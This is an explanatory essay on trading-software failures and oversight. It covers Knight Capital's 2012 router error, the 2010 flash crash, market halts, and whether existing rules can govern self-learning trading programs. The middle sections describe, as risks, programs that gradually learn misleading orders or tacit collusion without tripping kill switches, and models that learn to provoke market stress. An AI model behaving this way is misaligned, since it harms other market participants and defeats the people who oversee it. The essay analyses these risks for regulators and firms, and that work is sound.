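On 1 August 2012, a faulty software change nearly bankrupted Knight Capital, a large US share-trading firm. People, not the software itself, had made the change, and nobody had properly checked that it went as planned.

The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* traces the failure to Knight's router, the software that sent orders to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The code reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and no second person checked the installation.

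On the morning of 1 August, before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff emails that identified an error in the router. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and SEC investigators found that nobody acted on them. When trading began at 9:30, orders for the new programme reached the eighth server and switched on the old function. That function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares without retesting the old function, so the server kept sending orders.

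Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse, because the retail orders now switched on the old function on those servers too.

In 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. This left the firm with several billion dollars of positions it didn't want. It lost more than $460 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

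Testing the new code more thoroughly would not have prevented this, because the eighth server wasn't running it. The mismatch between the approved version and the version in use was an accident at Knight, but a self-modifying program creates one in normal operation. Knight's attempted repair also shows that returning to an earlier version is safe only if that version still works with everything around it.

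A simple comparison of the orders leaving Knight's router with the orders that had entered it could have limited the damage, even if nobody understood the fault. The SEC criticised Knight for not making this comparison and found that its capital limits could not stop orders that exceeded them. The market-access rule already required annual reviews, but Compliance Week reports that Knight mostly listed its existing controls and checked that they worked, instead of considering how the router might malfunction. A European firm could approach its yearly self-assessment the same way.

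### Halting a whole market

A kill switch stops one firm's trading, but sometimes the danger comes from many firms reacting to one another. On 6 May 2010, US share indexes that were already down about 4% fell by another 5% or 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The joint investigation by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) focused on a program selling $4.1 billion of index futures for a mutual fund. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

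If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in a minute, a program following a rule like this would sell about 900 in the next. When high-speed traders began passing contracts rapidly among themselves, volume rose, and the program sold faster into a falling market. The other traders' behaviour changed, partly in response to the program's sales, while its rule stayed the same. The US authorities later also blamed a trader who had been spoofing the same market that day.

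A five-second pause in futures trading gave buyers time to return, and prices began to recover. US exchanges have since introduced short pauses for individual shares whose prices move too sharply, and have revised their market-wide halts. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

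### What a kill switch cannot stop

These measures respond to sudden disorder. An index that fell by 0.3% a day for 25 trading days would lose more than 7% without triggering a halt. That is sensible, because prices often fall for good reasons, but it means halts don't protect against gradual change.

A kill switch has a similar limit, because somebody has to decide to use it. If a program slowly learned to place misleading orders, or to hold back from competing as the algorithms in Dou and colleagues' simulations did, its orders might all be of normal size and its profits would probably look healthy. Staff would have no obvious moment to stop it. Surveillance software offers better protection against known forms of manipulation, but it may not detect a new one.

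Firms can also start to behave alike without communicating, because their programs may learn from the same prices, use the same supplier's model and be trained to maximize the same reward. Suppose ten firms each buy or sell $10 million of a share every day. If their decisions are unrelated, many of the orders offset each other, and the net total is typically about $32 million ($10 million × √10). If all ten programs learn the same rule, the net total is $100 million. No firm is trading more than before, so checking each firm against its own limits would not reveal the change.

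Human traders and locked programs can crowd into the same positions too. In August 2007, several US hedge funds with similar computer-driven strategies lost heavily over a few days, although the main share indexes moved much less. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suggested that one large fund had sold its holdings quickly, causing losses for others with the same positions and making them sell too. Learning could make such crowding more common by leading separate programs to the same profitable pattern. It could also make crowding less common if the programs started from different data or were rewarded for avoiding crowded trades.

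The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, warned in April 2025 that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react alike under stress. It also said that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, had named correlated trading as one of AI's risks in 2024, and in October 2025 it addressed how authorities could monitor firms' use of AI. Neither body claimed that self-learning programs had already caused a crisis.

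### Whether the existing rules are enough

Several regulators have chosen to rely on their existing rules for AI. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposal on conflicts of interest that arise when brokers and advisers use predictive software with investors. CFTC staff reminded firms in December 2024 that their existing duties applied when they used AI. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, reported in March 2025 that some of its members were applying existing rules to AI while others were writing rules specifically for it.

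There are good reasons to rely on existing rules. They hold a firm responsible for its orders, even when those orders result from what a program learned. ESMA applies this even to algorithms a firm buys from a supplier, and expects the firm to be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent. Order limits work on both locked and learning programs. Special rules for AI need a definition of AI, and the US bank guidance shows how a definition can leave out the systems that change most. Existing rules also covered Knight's failure. The SEC found that Knight had broken the market-access rule, which was already in force.

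But Knight's failure was sudden, visible and ruinous for the firm, so it had every reason to prevent a repetition. A gradual change may harm only other people. If a program learns to profit from collusion or from a distorted price, the firm gains, yet the rules depend on the firm to notice the change and judge whether it is material. The EU's most useful definition of a material change is in a non-binding briefing, and the US market-access rule doesn't require retesting. In April 2026 the Dutch regulator judged that self-learning models pose the greatest challenge to traditional oversight, which seems right for this kind of change.

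The existing rules therefore look adequate for limiting a sudden loss at one firm, if the firm obeys them, but weak against slow changes within a firm and similar changes across many firms. Regulators could reduce the first weakness fairly cheaply by requiring firms to keep every set of weights or instructions they traded with, and to retest a program once its behaviour differed by a stated amount from that of the last tested version. Large firms probably save much of this data already, but smaller ones would have to pay for storage and testing that might never reveal a problem.

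Detecting correlated behaviour requires someone who can see several firms at once. A supervisor could send the same hypothetical market scenario to each large firm, which would run it through its current program and report only the resulting orders, so no firm would have to hand over its algorithm. If nine out of ten programs sold the same shares in the first minute, the supervisor would have found a danger that none of the firms could see alone. The exercise would not show how the programs reacted to one another's sales unless the supervisor recalculated prices and sent out the next minute of the scenario. Because the programs would keep learning, a reassuring result might no longer hold three months later.
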